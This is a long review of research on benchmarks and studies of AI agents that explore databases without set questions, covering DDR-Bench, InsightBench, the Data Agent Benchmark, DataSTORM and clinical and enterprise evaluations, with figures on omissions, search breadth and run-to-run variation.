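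None of these studies included the most direct test, in which two groups of agents would explore the same database, only one group would have a hypothesis, and the data would contain a planted anomaly that the hypothesis doesn't cover. Both groups would need the same number of queries left for open exploration. Otherwise, as in the gorilla experiment, the group with the hypothesis might miss the anomaly because it had more work to do.

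## Benchmarks of open-ended database exploration

Players in the 2-4-6 task knew there was a rule to find, but Liu and colleagues did not tell agents that there was anything to find in DDR-Bench, the benchmark in *Hunt Instead of Wait* (February 2026).

### A database and no question

The agent gets SQL and Python tools, a short description of the tables, and an instruction such as "Start analysing the user with userid=2048". It makes one tool call per turn, can see all its earlier results, and decides when to stop. The researchers gave it no topic, though they urged it to keep exploring and to write more complex queries as it went. They set no limit on turns, but stopped a few runs at 100 because the model was stuck debugging its code.

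Each run investigates one patient, person or company:

| Database | Contents | Records | Cases | Facts on the checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Emergency and intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital | Over 200 million | 100 patients | 774 |
| GLOBEM | Phone and wearable-sensor data | Over 55,000 | 91 people | 435 |
| 10-K | Financial figures from US companies' annual reports | Over 3 million | 100 companies | 849 |

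The agent is not given the text and survey answers that the checklists are based on. For the hospital and company data, GPT-5 mini extracted the facts from the text, and more than fifty experts helped check that an analyst could work out each fact from the tables. GPT-5 mini also grades whether an agent's findings support each fact, and its grades largely matched those of human annotators.

The facts for the wearable data are changes in survey answers, such as whether a person's anxiety improved, worsened or stayed the same. GPT-5 mini reads the agent's findings and picks one of the three answers. A random guess would be right a third of the time and the best model scored only 42%, so we can learn little about exploration from these results.

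### Facts that the agent found but did not report

After each turn, the harness prompts the agent's model for a short note on what the latest result showed, and at the end of the run the agent writes a report. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, an average of 47.7% across notes, reports and all three databases. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 38.8%, GLM-4.6 37.5% and GPT-5.2 37.1%. Newer models probably do better.

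These are the percentages of checklist facts that the notes and the final reports supported:

| Model | Hospital: notes | Hospital: report | Companies: notes | Companies: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34 | 33 | 77 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27 | 28 | 61 | 38 |
| GLM-4.6 | 23 | 24 | 60 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 30 | 45 | 41 |

On the company data, DeepSeek-V3.2's notes supported 61% of the facts, but its reports supported only 38%. The model had retrieved and correctly interpreted the evidence for many of the missing facts, but left them out of the report. Asking more questions or showing longer tool results wouldn't fix these omissions. Some loss is natural because a report has to be shorter than dozens of notes, but GPT-5.1's reports on the companies supported more facts than its notes did (45% against 38%).

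### How widely and how evenly agents search

Liu and colleagues also counted how often each agent used each field, or column, in the database. Coverage is the share of all fields that the agent used at least once. Exploration entropy measures how evenly the agent spread its attention over the fields it used. If a fraction pᵢ of all its accesses went to field i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy H over n fields is at most log₂ n, so H / log₂ n is a normalised entropy. It equals 1 when the agent uses all n fields equally often and falls towards 0 as the agent concentrates on a few of them.

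Suppose the courier company's database has 20 columns, and two agents explore it:

- Agent A uses four columns, four times each. Its coverage is 4/20, or 20%. Each column has a share of 1/4, so H = 4 × 1/4 × log₂ 4 = 2. Since log₂ 4 is also 2, the normalised entropy is 1.
- Agent B uses one column seven times and seven others once each. Its coverage is 8/20, or 40%. The first column has a share of 1/2 and the others 1/14 each, so H = 1/2 × log₂ 2 + 7 × 1/14 × log₂ 14 ≈ 2.40. Dividing by log₂ 8, which is 3, gives about 0.80.

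Agent A resembles the weaker models in the benchmark. The Qwen and Gemini models tended to use few fields and to use them about equally, so their searches were both narrow and shallow. Runs with moderate breadth and depth tended to support more facts, most clearly on the hospital data. Claude and GPT each searched consistently across cases, while GLM-4.6 varied a lot.

This doesn't prove that a balanced search causes better results, because a stronger model may both search better and interpret its findings better. The two measures also don't show which columns an agent combined. If an agent used `amount` in one query and `staff_account` in another, both would count towards its coverage, even if it never totalled refunds by staff account.

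### What happens when the agent gets the questions

To see how much depends on choosing what to ask, Liu and colleagues turned each checklist fact into a question and gave the questions to one model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. These are the percentages of facts it got right:

| Database | Own questions: notes | Own questions: report | Given the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 16.8 | 20.8 | 27.1 |
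| Companies | 45.6 | 31.1 | 70.6 |
| Wearables | 35.4 | 32.9 | 32.0 |
| Average | 32.6 | 28.3 | 43.2 |

On the company data, giving the model questions raised its score 25 points above the score for its own notes. The tables contained the evidence for these extra facts, and the model could find and interpret it once it had a question to answer. It therefore missed many facts because it hadn't asked the relevant questions, rather than because it couldn't carry out the analysis.

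The comparison probably overstates the effect, because a question can contain a hint. "Was a single-balloon enteroscopy performed or planned?" names the procedure to look for, and a guess of yes would be correct. An agent that works on one question at a time can also run more queries for each fact.

On the hospital data, the model missed almost three-quarters of the facts even when it had the questions, so a missing hypothesis can't explain most of its failures there. On the wearable data, its score fell to about chance. Knowing that the question was about anxiety didn't help, because the model couldn't infer anxiety from phone use.

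### Why agents missed 206 facts

Liu and colleagues also randomly sampled 206 missed facts from all the models and databases, and read the runs to find out why the agents had missed them. They attributed 58% to insufficient exploration, where the agent either never reached the relevant tables or columns, or found the right data but ran only simple queries on it. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true share is between about 51% and 65%, and it could be quite different for any one model.

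In most of the other cases, the agent had looked in the right place but misused the evidence. Some agents mistook a downward trend for an upward one, and the stronger models often claimed causes that the data didn't support. Weaker models got stuck in repeated debugging. None of the categories the researchers describe covers truncated results, so the annotation doesn't show how often agents missed a fact because of a row limit, as happened with the incomplete medication lists.

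The researchers blame insufficient breadth mainly on agents stopping too early. Some models ended their runs while their scores were still rising, and stronger models generally explored for more turns. The researchers also measured how likely Qwen models were to end a run after each turn. This probability rose steadily for Qwen3 as evidence accumulated, but it went up and down for the older Qwen2.5, as if stopping had little to do with what the model had found.

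Increasing the size of Qwen2.5 tenfold raised accuracy by less than three points, and a longer context window did not consistently help.

With a larger reasoning budget, Qwen3-Next averaged 12 turns per company instead of 28. Its score for notes fell from 46% to 36%, but its score for reports rose from 31% to 37%. It apparently found fewer facts but used them better. On the other two databases, no score changed by more than 1.4 points.

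Adding a memory note also had mixed effects. The harness replaced older turns with a running summary that the model could read and update, which left more room for new results. The model then tended to read more data per turn and stop sooner. Its reports got worse on the company data (from 31% to 25%) and the hospital data (from 21% to 14%), and slightly better on the wearable data (from 33% to 36%).

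Adding other structure around the model also mostly lowered scores. The researchers tested three models on all three databases, and dividing the work among several agents lowered scores in all nine cases. Having the model plan first helped in two cases, both on the company data, and hurt in the other seven. These were general-purpose designs, so a planner and executor built for databases might do better.

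### Narrow queries late in a run

The strongest evidence in DDR-Bench for deductive querying comes from the last part of each run. Liu and colleagues plotted the share of facts found against tokens used, and the curves stayed low for a long time, then rose steeply near the end. By then, the best models were testing specific hypotheses with complex queries that returned very little, often just a yes or no.

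In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent more than 45 turns on the records of a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. It then ran a single query that counted the patient's hospital stays with each of five conditions relevant to stroke risk. The five-row result showed high blood pressure recorded in all 18 stays and diabetes in 17.

The late queries' success depended partly on the agent's earlier, broader search, which showed it what to test. Claude, GLM and DeepSeek began their rapid improvement later than models that levelled off at lower scores. Queries with one-line answers look especially productive when measured in facts per token, but measured by turns, progress slowed towards the end of a run. An agent scored against a checklist of specific facts gets credit for confirming them, but no comparable credit for a broad search that finds something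 not on the list.

### InsightBench and its baseline agent

Sahu, Puri and colleagues (2024) built *InsightBench* by planting findings in the data instead of taking them from existing text. It has 100 business datasets of 500 rows each, covering subjects such as IT incidents, spending and equipment, with 475 reference insights in total. In one dataset, they made the time needed to resolve an incident grow steadily over the year. Each dataset comes with a goal, such as analysing how unevenly incidents are distributed across categories.

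The baseline agent, AgentPoirot, follows a fixed routine. It first computes statistics for every column, including the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of numeric columns and five values from each text column. It uses these statistics and the goal to ask three broad questions, answers them by writing and running Python code, and then asks four follow-up questions about each. This produces 15 insights, which it summarises at the end. Each follow-up builds on a single earlier answer. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) describes a variant that can combine several earlier insights to form a new question.

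An LLM judge rates the agent's best match for each reference insight, and the score is the average of these ratings. AgentPoirot scored 0.60 using GPT-4o. When Sahu and colleagues replaced the specific goals with "I want to find interesting trends in this dataset", the score fell to 0.40.

AgentPoirot had column statistics in both conditions, so they didn't make up for the loss of a specific goal. But the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that it explored badly, because the experts wrote the reference insights with the specific goal in mind. An agent with a general goal may find true and useful things that aren't on the list.

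The specific goals may also explain why asking a wider range of questions barely affected scores on this benchmark, since extra viewpoints add little when the goal already points to the planted trend. Limiting AgentPoirot's follow-ups to one type of question lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.51 with Llama-3 as its model. *DataSage* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several simulated specialists propose questions from different viewpoints, and removing that step lowered its score by less than 0.01.

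Scores also depend on how strong the planted pattern is. Sahu and colleagues varied the slope of the trend in resolution times from −0.1 to 0.9. No model found the trend at slopes below 0.1, but GPT-4o found it every time at slopes above that.

### Disputed labels and judges

Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *InsightEval*, examined a sample of 50 items from InsightBench and found many faults. Some goals were too vague to define an analysis, some questions referred to columns that weren't in the table, and some items repeated each other. In one dataset, two reference insights both amount to the finding that most hardware incidents involve printers, so an agent that notices this gets credit twice. Liu and colleagues, in *Hunt Instead of Wait*, raise the more basic objection that finding a planted pattern is closer to information retrieval than to open-ended analysis.

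The choice of judge matters at least as much as the labels. InsightBench uses Llama-3, which *DataSTORM* rejected as a judge because it gave nearly every finding the same mark. *DataSage* used a different judging method and reports an InsightBench score of 0.33 for AgentPoirot with GPT-4o, compared with the original 0.60. Sahu and colleagues had found the two methods similar in a small comparison, so other differences in set-up may have contributed. Either way, scores from different papers aren't comparable, even when the benchmark and the agent have the same names.

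Zhu and colleagues built a revised benchmark, InsightEval, with ten reference insights for each of 100 tables. It averages two judges' marks and adds a precision score, which measures how well each of the agent's insights matches a reference insight. Precision was slightly higher than recall on average (0.47 against 0.44). Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents stick to safe findings and explore too narrowly. Such a small gap is weak evidence for this, and precision here doesn't measure whether the agent's insights are true.

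Systems such as AgentPoirot scored higher than simpler agents on InsightEval, but extra structure usually lowered scores on DDR-Bench. Differences between the tasks may explain these results. A fixed routine of follow-up questions helps an agent that would otherwise stop after one analysis, but the basic agent in DDR-Bench could already keep querying until it ended the run.

### Different results from the same data

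Average scores can also hide how much an agent's results vary between runs. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation with a simulated supply chain. Some producers deliver poor-quality goods, but no column records quality. The agent has to trace falling sales back through the stores and the wholesaler, and name the combinations of supplier and product that caused the decline.

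The score is the Jaccard index, the number of correct pairs the agent names divided by the number of pairs that appear in either its answer or the true list. If there are four true pairs and the agent names three of them plus one wrong pair, it scores 3/5, or 0.6. Fifteen configurations of models and reasoning effort each had five runs under each of four conditions, for a total of 300 runs. To measure instability, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the five scores by their mean:

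| Configuration | Mean score | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 0.10 | 2.00 |

One successful run and four scores of zero produce the value of 2.00 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. An agent like this can find part of the answer, but someone who runs it once will probably get nothing. If each run has a one-in-five chance of success, five runs have a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵), but the user would still have to work out which of the five answers to believe.

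Several configurations achieved perfect scores in some runs, so the data contained enough evidence to solve the problem. Łabędzki and colleagues suggest that the models found a workable strategy in some runs and not in others. Adding ready-made summary tables to the raw data made no clear difference (the mean score was 0.40 with them and 0.41 without), and neither did a less ambiguous prompt. A weaker signal in the data lowered the mean score to 0.23.

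This was a single simulated business, and the agents knew they were looking for a quality problem. But other researchers have seen similar variation in ordinary analysis tasks. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that output differed between runs with identical settings, and *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) found substantial variation in hypothesis testing and data visualisation. A miss in one run is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't find something. DDR-Bench's stability check doesn't show how much exploration varies between runs, because the researchers repeated only the grading.

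### What a fixed list of findings cannot measure

A reference list contains only what somebody already knew. In one DDR-Bench run on the wearable data, the agent found that a person's phone unlocks jumped from about 34 to 102 a day starting on 30 April 2018. An analyst would want to know about such an abrupt change, but the checklist covers only survey answers, so the finding could earn credit only if it helped the grader answer a question about mood or social life.

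Liu and colleagues tested whether their checklists undervalue agents that investigate things the checklists don't cover. They took the notes that hadn't contributed to any checklist item and had GPT-5 mini judge which of two models had produced the more useful ones. The resulting ranking was close to the ranking by checklist score, which is good evidence that the checklists don't badly distort comparisons between models. The test doesn't show whether any agent found the most important anomaly in a particular database, because nobody knows what that anomaly is.

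InsightEval gives credit for a new insight if at least two of three models judge it correct. Zhu and colleagues describe giving these judges the goal, the column information and earlier insights, not the full table. With only that information, the judges can reject an implausible claim, but they can't reliably detect a plausible number that is wrong.

Checklists also tend to count every item equally. In one hospital patient's checklist, the first item is that she is female, and the ninth is that she has metastatic stomach cancer. An agent that reports her sex but misses the cancer gets the same score as one that does the opposite.

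Benchmarks of open-ended exploration often don't penalize false findings. InsightBench scores only the best match for each reference insight, so an agent can raise its score by reporting more insights, whether or not the extra ones are true. DDR-Bench doesn't penalize false claims about things that aren't on its checklist.

When a fact is missing from the report, a checklist score also doesn't show whether a row limit hid it, no query reached it, or the agent found it but left it out. Someone has to read the transcript of the run to find out.

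## Studies of failed runs and of agents in working use

Several groups have read failed runs and sorted them by cause. In most of these studies the agent was given its question, so it couldn't fail by choosing the wrong thing to investigate. The failures are mostly errors of calculation and interpretation, although some of these errors hide rows or columns, much as a truncated result does.

### Wrong answers in the Data Agent Benchmark

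For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), Ma, Shankar and colleagues interviewed six companies building data-analysis agents and designed the Data Agent Benchmark around the difficulties the companies described. The benchmark has 104 questions on 17 datasets, and each question needs data from at least two databases. The researchers deliberately made the data messy, for example by giving the same book different identifiers in two tables or moving its publication date into a sentence of free text. GPT-5.5 did best, with 57% of its answers correct.

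Two of the researchers read 30 failed runs on one dataset and defined five kinds of failure, one of which covers crashes and timeouts. GPT-5 then sorted 196 runs with wrong answers into the other four, and GPT-5.4 repeated the exercise as a check:

| Kind of failure | Example | GPT-5's labels | GPT-5.4's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt | The agent gives up without running a query | 1% | 1% |
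| Wrong plan | It averages the books' average ratings instead of all the individual ratings | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong data | It looks for a book's language in the description, but another column holds it | 11% | 13% |
| Wrong implementation | Its search for publication years picks up part of an ISBN | 57% | 44% |

When one of the researchers labelled 30 runs by hand, 20 labels matched GPT-5's exactly, 3 matched in part and 7 disagreed. The two models divided errors between planning and implementation quite differently, so the proportion of each is uncertain. But both attributed far fewer errors to wrong data than to either of these, which suggests that an agent given a set question usually finds the right tables and columns.

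These agents received a description of every database and hints about the faults in the data. Without this help, their overall scores fell by only two to five percentage points.

### Omissions under other names

The benchmark has no error category for truncated results. In the harness that Ma and colleagues built for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model saw the first 10,000 characters of a long result and could open the rest from a file, but the labels don't show how often it mistook the first part for the whole. If an agent itself limits how much data it fetches, the benchmark counts this as a planning error. One agent, asked to list children's books with an average rating of at least 4.5 in reviews since 2020, fetched only 200 reviews and 500 books and answered from those.

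Implementation errors can remove rows from an analysis too. The agents used regular expressions, which are patterns that match text of a particular form, to extract dates from sentences. When a pattern misses a date, the row can drop out without any error message. The patent dataset contained phrases such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and no agent wrote patterns that covered all the variants. None of the agents answered any patent question correctly in the main experiment.

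In one example from the wrong-data class, an agent had to find books in English. The `details` column held the language, but the agent's query fetched titles, authors, categories and descriptions without it, so its later search for "English" could not work.

Under its instructions, GPT-5 also had to base its labels only on the tool calls that contributed to the final answer and ignore abandoned exploration. This restriction makes sense when there is one correct answer, but it means that an agent could notice an anomaly, drop it and receive no label for doing so.

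Ma and colleagues also compared runs with and without the hints, which shows whether agents look for faults nobody has mentioned. In a dataset of US government contracts, the identifiers contained errors such as the letter O in place of a zero. Without the hint, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never discovered the errors. They also made fewer tool calls per run, with Claude averaging 39.4 instead of 53.5 and Gemini 22.7 instead of 48.9.

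Yet the hint about the errors didn't raise these two models' scores. Claude answered 34% of the contract questions correctly with the hint and 40% without it, and Gemini answered 40% with it and 42% without. Only GPT-5.5 did better with the hint (50% against 38%). On another dataset, an agent replaced a correct answer with a wrong one because of a hint that applied to other questions.

Ma and colleagues left out open-ended questions such as "why are my sales going down?" because these have no single stable answer. Their percentages therefore don't cover the tasks where an agent has the most opportunity to miss something.

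### Ten kinds of failure in longer tasks

In *AgenticDataBench*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 344 longer tasks, such as modelling credit risk or combining the returns of several funds. Of these tasks, 102 come from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. The reference solutions average 114 lines of code. The researchers paired four harnesses with three models. The best pair, OpenAI's Codex harness with the model Kimi-K2.5, scored 48.8%.

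They divide failures into ten categories. Three concern the run itself: exceeding the overall limit on steps or time, exceeding the time limit for one step, and failing to recover from an error. The other seven are areas of skill:

- handling file formats
- preparing data
- manipulating data
- analysing data
- building models
- drawing charts
- general skills such as SQL and shell commands

Experts listed the skills that each reference solution required. A language model then compared the agent's work with the reference solution to find the skills the agent had misused.

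Data analysis accounted for the largest share of failures, although it was not the skill the tasks used most. The errors often arose when agents validated data, summarised it or calculated statistics, and they could carry over into later steps. A missed anomaly could count as a data-analysis failure only if the reference solution contained the check that would have revealed it.

Fewer than 0.6% of tasks exceeded the overall limits, so agents seldom failed because they ran out of budget. Sun and colleagues reran a sample of up to ten failed tasks with higher limits, and the scores didn't improve significantly. The extra steps mostly prolonged unproductive loops. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a larger budget does little to help an agent that already has a question and is stuck trying to answer it.

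### Queries that measure the wrong thing

A query can run without error, use the right table and still measure something other than what the user asked about. Mahmud and Kandogan (2026), in *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, call this an operationalisation failure. They tested an agent based on GPT-4o on 236 requests about finance, human resources and road safety, and gave it column descriptions, sample values and precomputed summary statistics. It failed in this way on 153 requests (65%). They also tested it on requests from BIRD, a public benchmark, that the benchmark's creators had labelled as challenging. The agent produced a working query for 130 of these, and 88 of those queries had the same failure.

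Mahmud and Kandogan sorted the 153 failures into five classes:

| What the agent got wrong | Request | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comparison | "Severe collisions" | Collisions with at least 10 people injured | 28% |
| A process over time | "Sustained negative balance" | Any balance below zero | 26% |
| An outside rule | "Reportable incident" | Incidents above a severity level inferred from the data | 19% |
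| The meaning of a count | "Most demanding job titles" | The most frequent job titles | 14% |
| A calculation | "Highest fatality rate" | The highest number of deaths | 13% |

Summary statistics can't fix the failures that involve outside rules. Suppose the courier company's insurer requires a report of every refund above £250. An agent can't work out that threshold from the minimum, maximum, mean and median of the refund column. It could use them to list the largest 1% of refunds, and the list would look plausible but be wrong. More statistics wouldn't help, because the threshold appears only in the insurance contract.

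Column statistics are also poorly suited to describing a process over time, because they don't depend on the order of the rows. They can be identical for an account that was overdrawn for six months in a row and one that was overdrawn in six scattered months.

Statistics should help most with comparisons. For example, an agent could define an unusually large withdrawal as one more than two standard deviations above the mean. This agent had profiling statistics but still tended to choose arbitrary round thresholds such as 10,000. Evidently, a model won't always use a relevant statistic in its prompt. Mahmud and Kandogan didn't run the agent without the statistics, so it might have done even worse on comparisons without them.

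The failure rate is uncertain. The researchers judged the queries by hand and report no measure of agreement between raters. Some queries also have more than one defensible reading. For example, someone who plans ambulance services might well define a severe collision by the number of injured people. GPT-4o is also an old model. A newer one would probably handle rates and trends over time better, but it still couldn't apply a company's reporting threshold unless someone supplied it.

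### Worked failures of AgentPoirot

In *DataSage*, Liu and colleagues describe how AgentPoirot, the baseline agent from InsightBench, lacked the information it needed to explain a sharp drop in sales in northern China in early February. It attributed the drop to random variation, but the drop coincided with the Spring Festival, a public holiday when much of the country's business stops.

DataSage can search the web for such background. Removing the search component lowered its InsightBench score from 0.353 to 0.332, a larger drop than removing either of the other two main components caused. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the idea that some findings depend on facts outside the database.

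Their other examples show AgentPoirot losing the answer at different points:

- It had to say which customer segments had become less profitable, but it calculated the change in revenue across all customers.
- To measure the effect of a summer marketing campaign, it joined a sales table with a marketing table by date. One table stored dates as text and the other as a date type, so no rows matched. It read the empty result as evidence that the campaign had no impact.
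- To explain a sudden fall in gross margin, it asked which product category had the largest rise in costs. It didn't ask whether the fall was concentrated in certain provinces or months.

In the first case, the agent had a good question but answered a different one. An overall total can stay flat while one segment collapses and another grows, so this substitution can hide the pattern the question was meant to find. A separate planner that saw only the short answer would be unable to detect the substitution.

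The failed join raised no error, but a row count would easily detect it, since a join of two full tables that returns zero rows is suspicious. AgentPoirot's code ran without errors about 95% of the time, so successful execution is a poor test of whether the answer is right.

The margin example is the only one of the three in which the agent never asked the revealing question. Liu and colleagues also measured how similar the questions were and found that AgentPoirot's tended to overlap or repeat. Six questions from DataSage covered a wider range than twelve from AgentPoirot. However, the researchers were promoting a competing system, and they chose the failures as illustrations without counting how often each kind occurred.

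### Business questions at an online marketplace

Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, checked a large online marketplace's internal agent against how the company's own analysts work. They ran each of 50 business questions three times on each of two unnamed model configurations. The faster configuration gave up early in 73% of runs and answered with real data in 21%. The configuration with more reasoning never gave up early, and it answered with real data in 73% of runs.

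For ten finance questions, the company's experts wrote down the answer and the tables and steps they expected. The stronger configuration used a table other than the approved one in 15 of 30 runs and skipped the expected breakdown in 27.

One question was how first-quarter revenue compared with the year before. In a representative run, the agent's figures were within about 0.3% of the experts', but it didn't split revenue into the number of projects and the revenue per project. Without that split, an agent can report an accurate total and still miss large changes. For example, if the number of projects fell by 20% and revenue per project rose by 25%, total revenue would be unchanged.

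A user who wants only the total might not need the breakdown, and Kolli and colleagues didn't test whether the agent would produce one if its instructions required it. But a grader who checked only the final answer would have missed the omission in all 27 runs.

The stronger configuration skipped the breakdown even though it looked up table structures an average of 6.4 times per run and exceeded its allowance for such lookups in 77% of runs. It was using the lookups to find the right tables, and an agent that has found the right table still has to work out how to break down the figures in it.

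Across the three repetitions, the agent used different tables or interpreted the question differently on 41 of the 50 questions, and it was fully stable on only one. Some of these changes may have been harmless, since two tables can hold the same figures. But a manager who asks a question once would not know that the agent might answer it differently the next day.

### The same error in repeated clinical analyses

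Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong answer. For *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), researchers at University College London gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the records of 7,802 patients with a disease that damages central vision. The data came from a published study with known results. The agent completed three kinds of task in three versions of Claude's interface, with three runs of each combination.

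In each of nine runs, the agent received only the data and had to propose two research questions. Six of the 18 questions concerned whether patients had completed their first course of injections, which the dataset recorded in a prominent yes-or-no column. On a five-point scale, the questions averaged 4.2 for importance and 3.0 for novelty. The more original ones, such as those about ethnic disparities, often needed information that the dataset didn't contain. The dataset's contents therefore limited what the agent could discover, as did its attention to obvious columns.

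In another nine runs, the agent received the outcomes to study and planned the analysis itself. For one outcome, seven of these runs included 5,794 cases instead of 5,978. In at least six of the seven, this happened because the agent's code selected values "more than" a threshold when the rule was "at least". Leaving out the 184 cases barely changed the median time to the outcome, so the error was not apparent from the main result. When the researchers supplied a detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs included the right number of cases.

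The agent also didn't check whether its statistical model suited the data. It used a Cox model, which assumes that a factor such as age changes a patient's chance of an outcome by the same proportion throughout the study. Several variables violated that assumption. None of the 18 analysis runs tested it, although one plan mentioned it. When the researchers asked for diagnostic checks, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs, so it had the skill to do them but didn't think to do so unprompted. The published analysis by human experts had the same fault, so this kind of omission isn't unique to language models.

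In one run, faulty code made it appear that patients who started with better sight kept good sight for a shorter time. The agent called this result paradoxical but explained it away, whereas a sceptical analyst would have suspected the code. The code had also produced 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the reference analysis.

### Newer models on research tasks

The agents in these studies used models that are no longer the strongest. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests newer models on its own regular work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, with an average of 65% of the available points. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects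 of its employees on any task.

In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and had trouble identifying the key findings. A data-analysis agent that did the same could accept the delay hypothesis after one supporting query, or leave its most important result out of the report, as DeepSeek-V3.2 often did on the company data in DDR-Bench. But Epoch's tasks cover much more than databases and come with instructions, so they don't show how often a current model would miss an anomaly while exploring alone.

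### Questions that leave no trace

Questions that an agent never asked seldom show up in its log. In the York example, a reviewer who knew nothing about the staff account could read the whole log without finding a mistake.

To notice the gap, the reviewer needs something to compare the log with. Kolli and colleagues had their experts' list of expected steps. DDR-Bench had its checklists, which let the researchers attribute 58% of the missed facts they sampled to insufficient exploration. A company that runs an agent on an unfamiliar database has no such list of steps or checklist to compare the log with.

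Other runs on the same data can partly fill that role. If one of three runs breaks refunds down by staff account, its log shows what the other two left out. This works best when runs differ as much as they did at the marketplace, but fails when they all miss the same thing, as the clinical runs did with the untested assumption.

A program can also list the columns that no query in the log used. At the courier company, that list would include the staff account. In a wide table, it would also include many columns that don't matter, and it would leave out any column the agent had used in the wrong combination.

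## DataSTORM: attaching summary statistics to every query result

DataSTORM, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues at Stanford published in April 2026, attaches summary statistics to every query result. This gives the planner extra information during the run, whereas a list of unused columns helps a reviewer only after the agent has finished. DataSTORM also has the planner build its research around a thesis, which could encourage deductive querying. The researchers removed each of these components in turn, so their results bear on whether summary statistics reduce omissions and whether deductive querying causes them.

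### From a topic to a report

A user gives DataSTORM a database and a topic, such as political violence in Ethiopia's Amhara region since the Fano insurgency began in 2023. The system then works through these stages:

1. *Web warm-start.* It gathers background on the topic from the web, and the planner reads this before asking anything.
2. *First questions.* The planner proposes a few questions that don't depend on each other's answers.
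3. *Queries.* The executor answers each question by trying out SQL until it settles on a final query.
4. *Further layers.* The planner reads the returned tables and asks follow-up questions, which form the next layer. It sends most of them to the database and the rest to the web.
5. *Bank of insights.* The system keeps a shared list of findings, and the planner's instructions forbid questions that the list already covers.
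6. *Working thesis.* After a preliminary exploration, a model proposes up to three theses of at most ten words each, along with a research strategy for each one. Later questions develop the thesis, and the system can revise it as evidence comes in.
7. *Report.* A model plans and drafts the report, checks cited sentences against their sources and edits the text.

A separate check on the consistency of the queries also runs during the research.

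The warm-start can supply facts that no query would return, but the planner also reads other people's explanations before it sees any data, so its first questions will probably follow those explanations. The bank of insights discourages repetition, which was one of AgentPoirot's weaknesses, but it can't point the planner to a column that no query has used.

### What the planner sees of each result

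Liu, Jiang and colleagues added the statistics to help a planner that can ask too few questions and sees only truncated tables. Each limit makes the other worse, because a planner with few questions needs clues about which ones to ask, and truncation removes some of those clues.

For every column of the returned table, the planner sees:

- the share of values that are distinct
- the five most frequent values
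- the minimum, maximum, median and mean

Suppose the executor lists 1,000 refunds at the courier company, approved by 40 staff accounts. The share of distinct values in the account column is 4%, so grouping refunds by account is probably sensible. For a column of refund numbers, the share would be 100%, and grouping by it would be pointless. If one York account approved more refunds than any other, it will be among the five most frequent values even if the planner can't see any of its rows.

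The list of frequent values is less useful when the query has grouped the data. In a table of total refunds by depot, each depot appears once, so none is more frequent than another. The maximum and median would still show whether one depot's total was far above the rest.

The researchers call this component inductive, but it works inductively only on the tables that the planner's questions produce. Even in those tables, it will miss most conditional anomalies.

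According to its instructions, the executor also sees only a sample of the database's output. But it can run Python on the complete result, so it can calculate almost any figure the planner requests.

### Making queries count the same thing

Figures from different queries are comparable only if the queries define their terms in the same way. Without a check, DataSTORM's queries sometimes used inconsistent definitions. One query restricted its count to Sudan, while another, supporting the same regional claim, covered every country. One searched for the Fano militia in two columns, while another also searched the associated-actor columns and the notes.

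Differences like these can create a false trend or hide a real one. If a query for 2023 searches two columns for an armed group and a query for 2024 searches four, the group will seem more active in 2024 even if its activity did not change.

In DataSTORM's query consistency check, a model compares the SQL for related questions. Where the filters differ, the model asks a follow-up question to get a common version. It isn't allowed to introduce variables that the queries don't already use, so it can make the queries consistent but may be unable to fix a mistake they all share.

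To test the check, the researchers had GPT-5 find groups of queries that referred to the same thing and judge whether their filters were equivalent. These are the average shares of consistent groups in reports on ten topics:

| What the queries should agree on | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base population | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Type of event | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Actor | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Method of counting | 0.50 | 0.45 |
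| Place | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Period | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.549 | 0.406 |

The check helped most with the base population, but queries about the same actor still usually disagreed. A report with nothing to compare in a category scores 1 for that category, so agreement among comparable queries may be lower than the scores in the table.

### Results on InsightBench

On InsightBench, DataSTORM's insight recall was 69.3% under one judge, compared with 49.9% for AgentPoirot. Under another judge, the figures were 61.9% and 47.1%. The paper's abstract calls the first gap a 19.4% relative improvement, but 19.4 is the difference in percentage points. The relative improvement is about 39% under the first judge and 31% under the second.

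DataSTORM therefore still leads when the judge changes, although its lead shrinks by about a quarter. The scores are average ratings, so 69.3% doesn't mean that DataSTORM found 69.3% of the insights.

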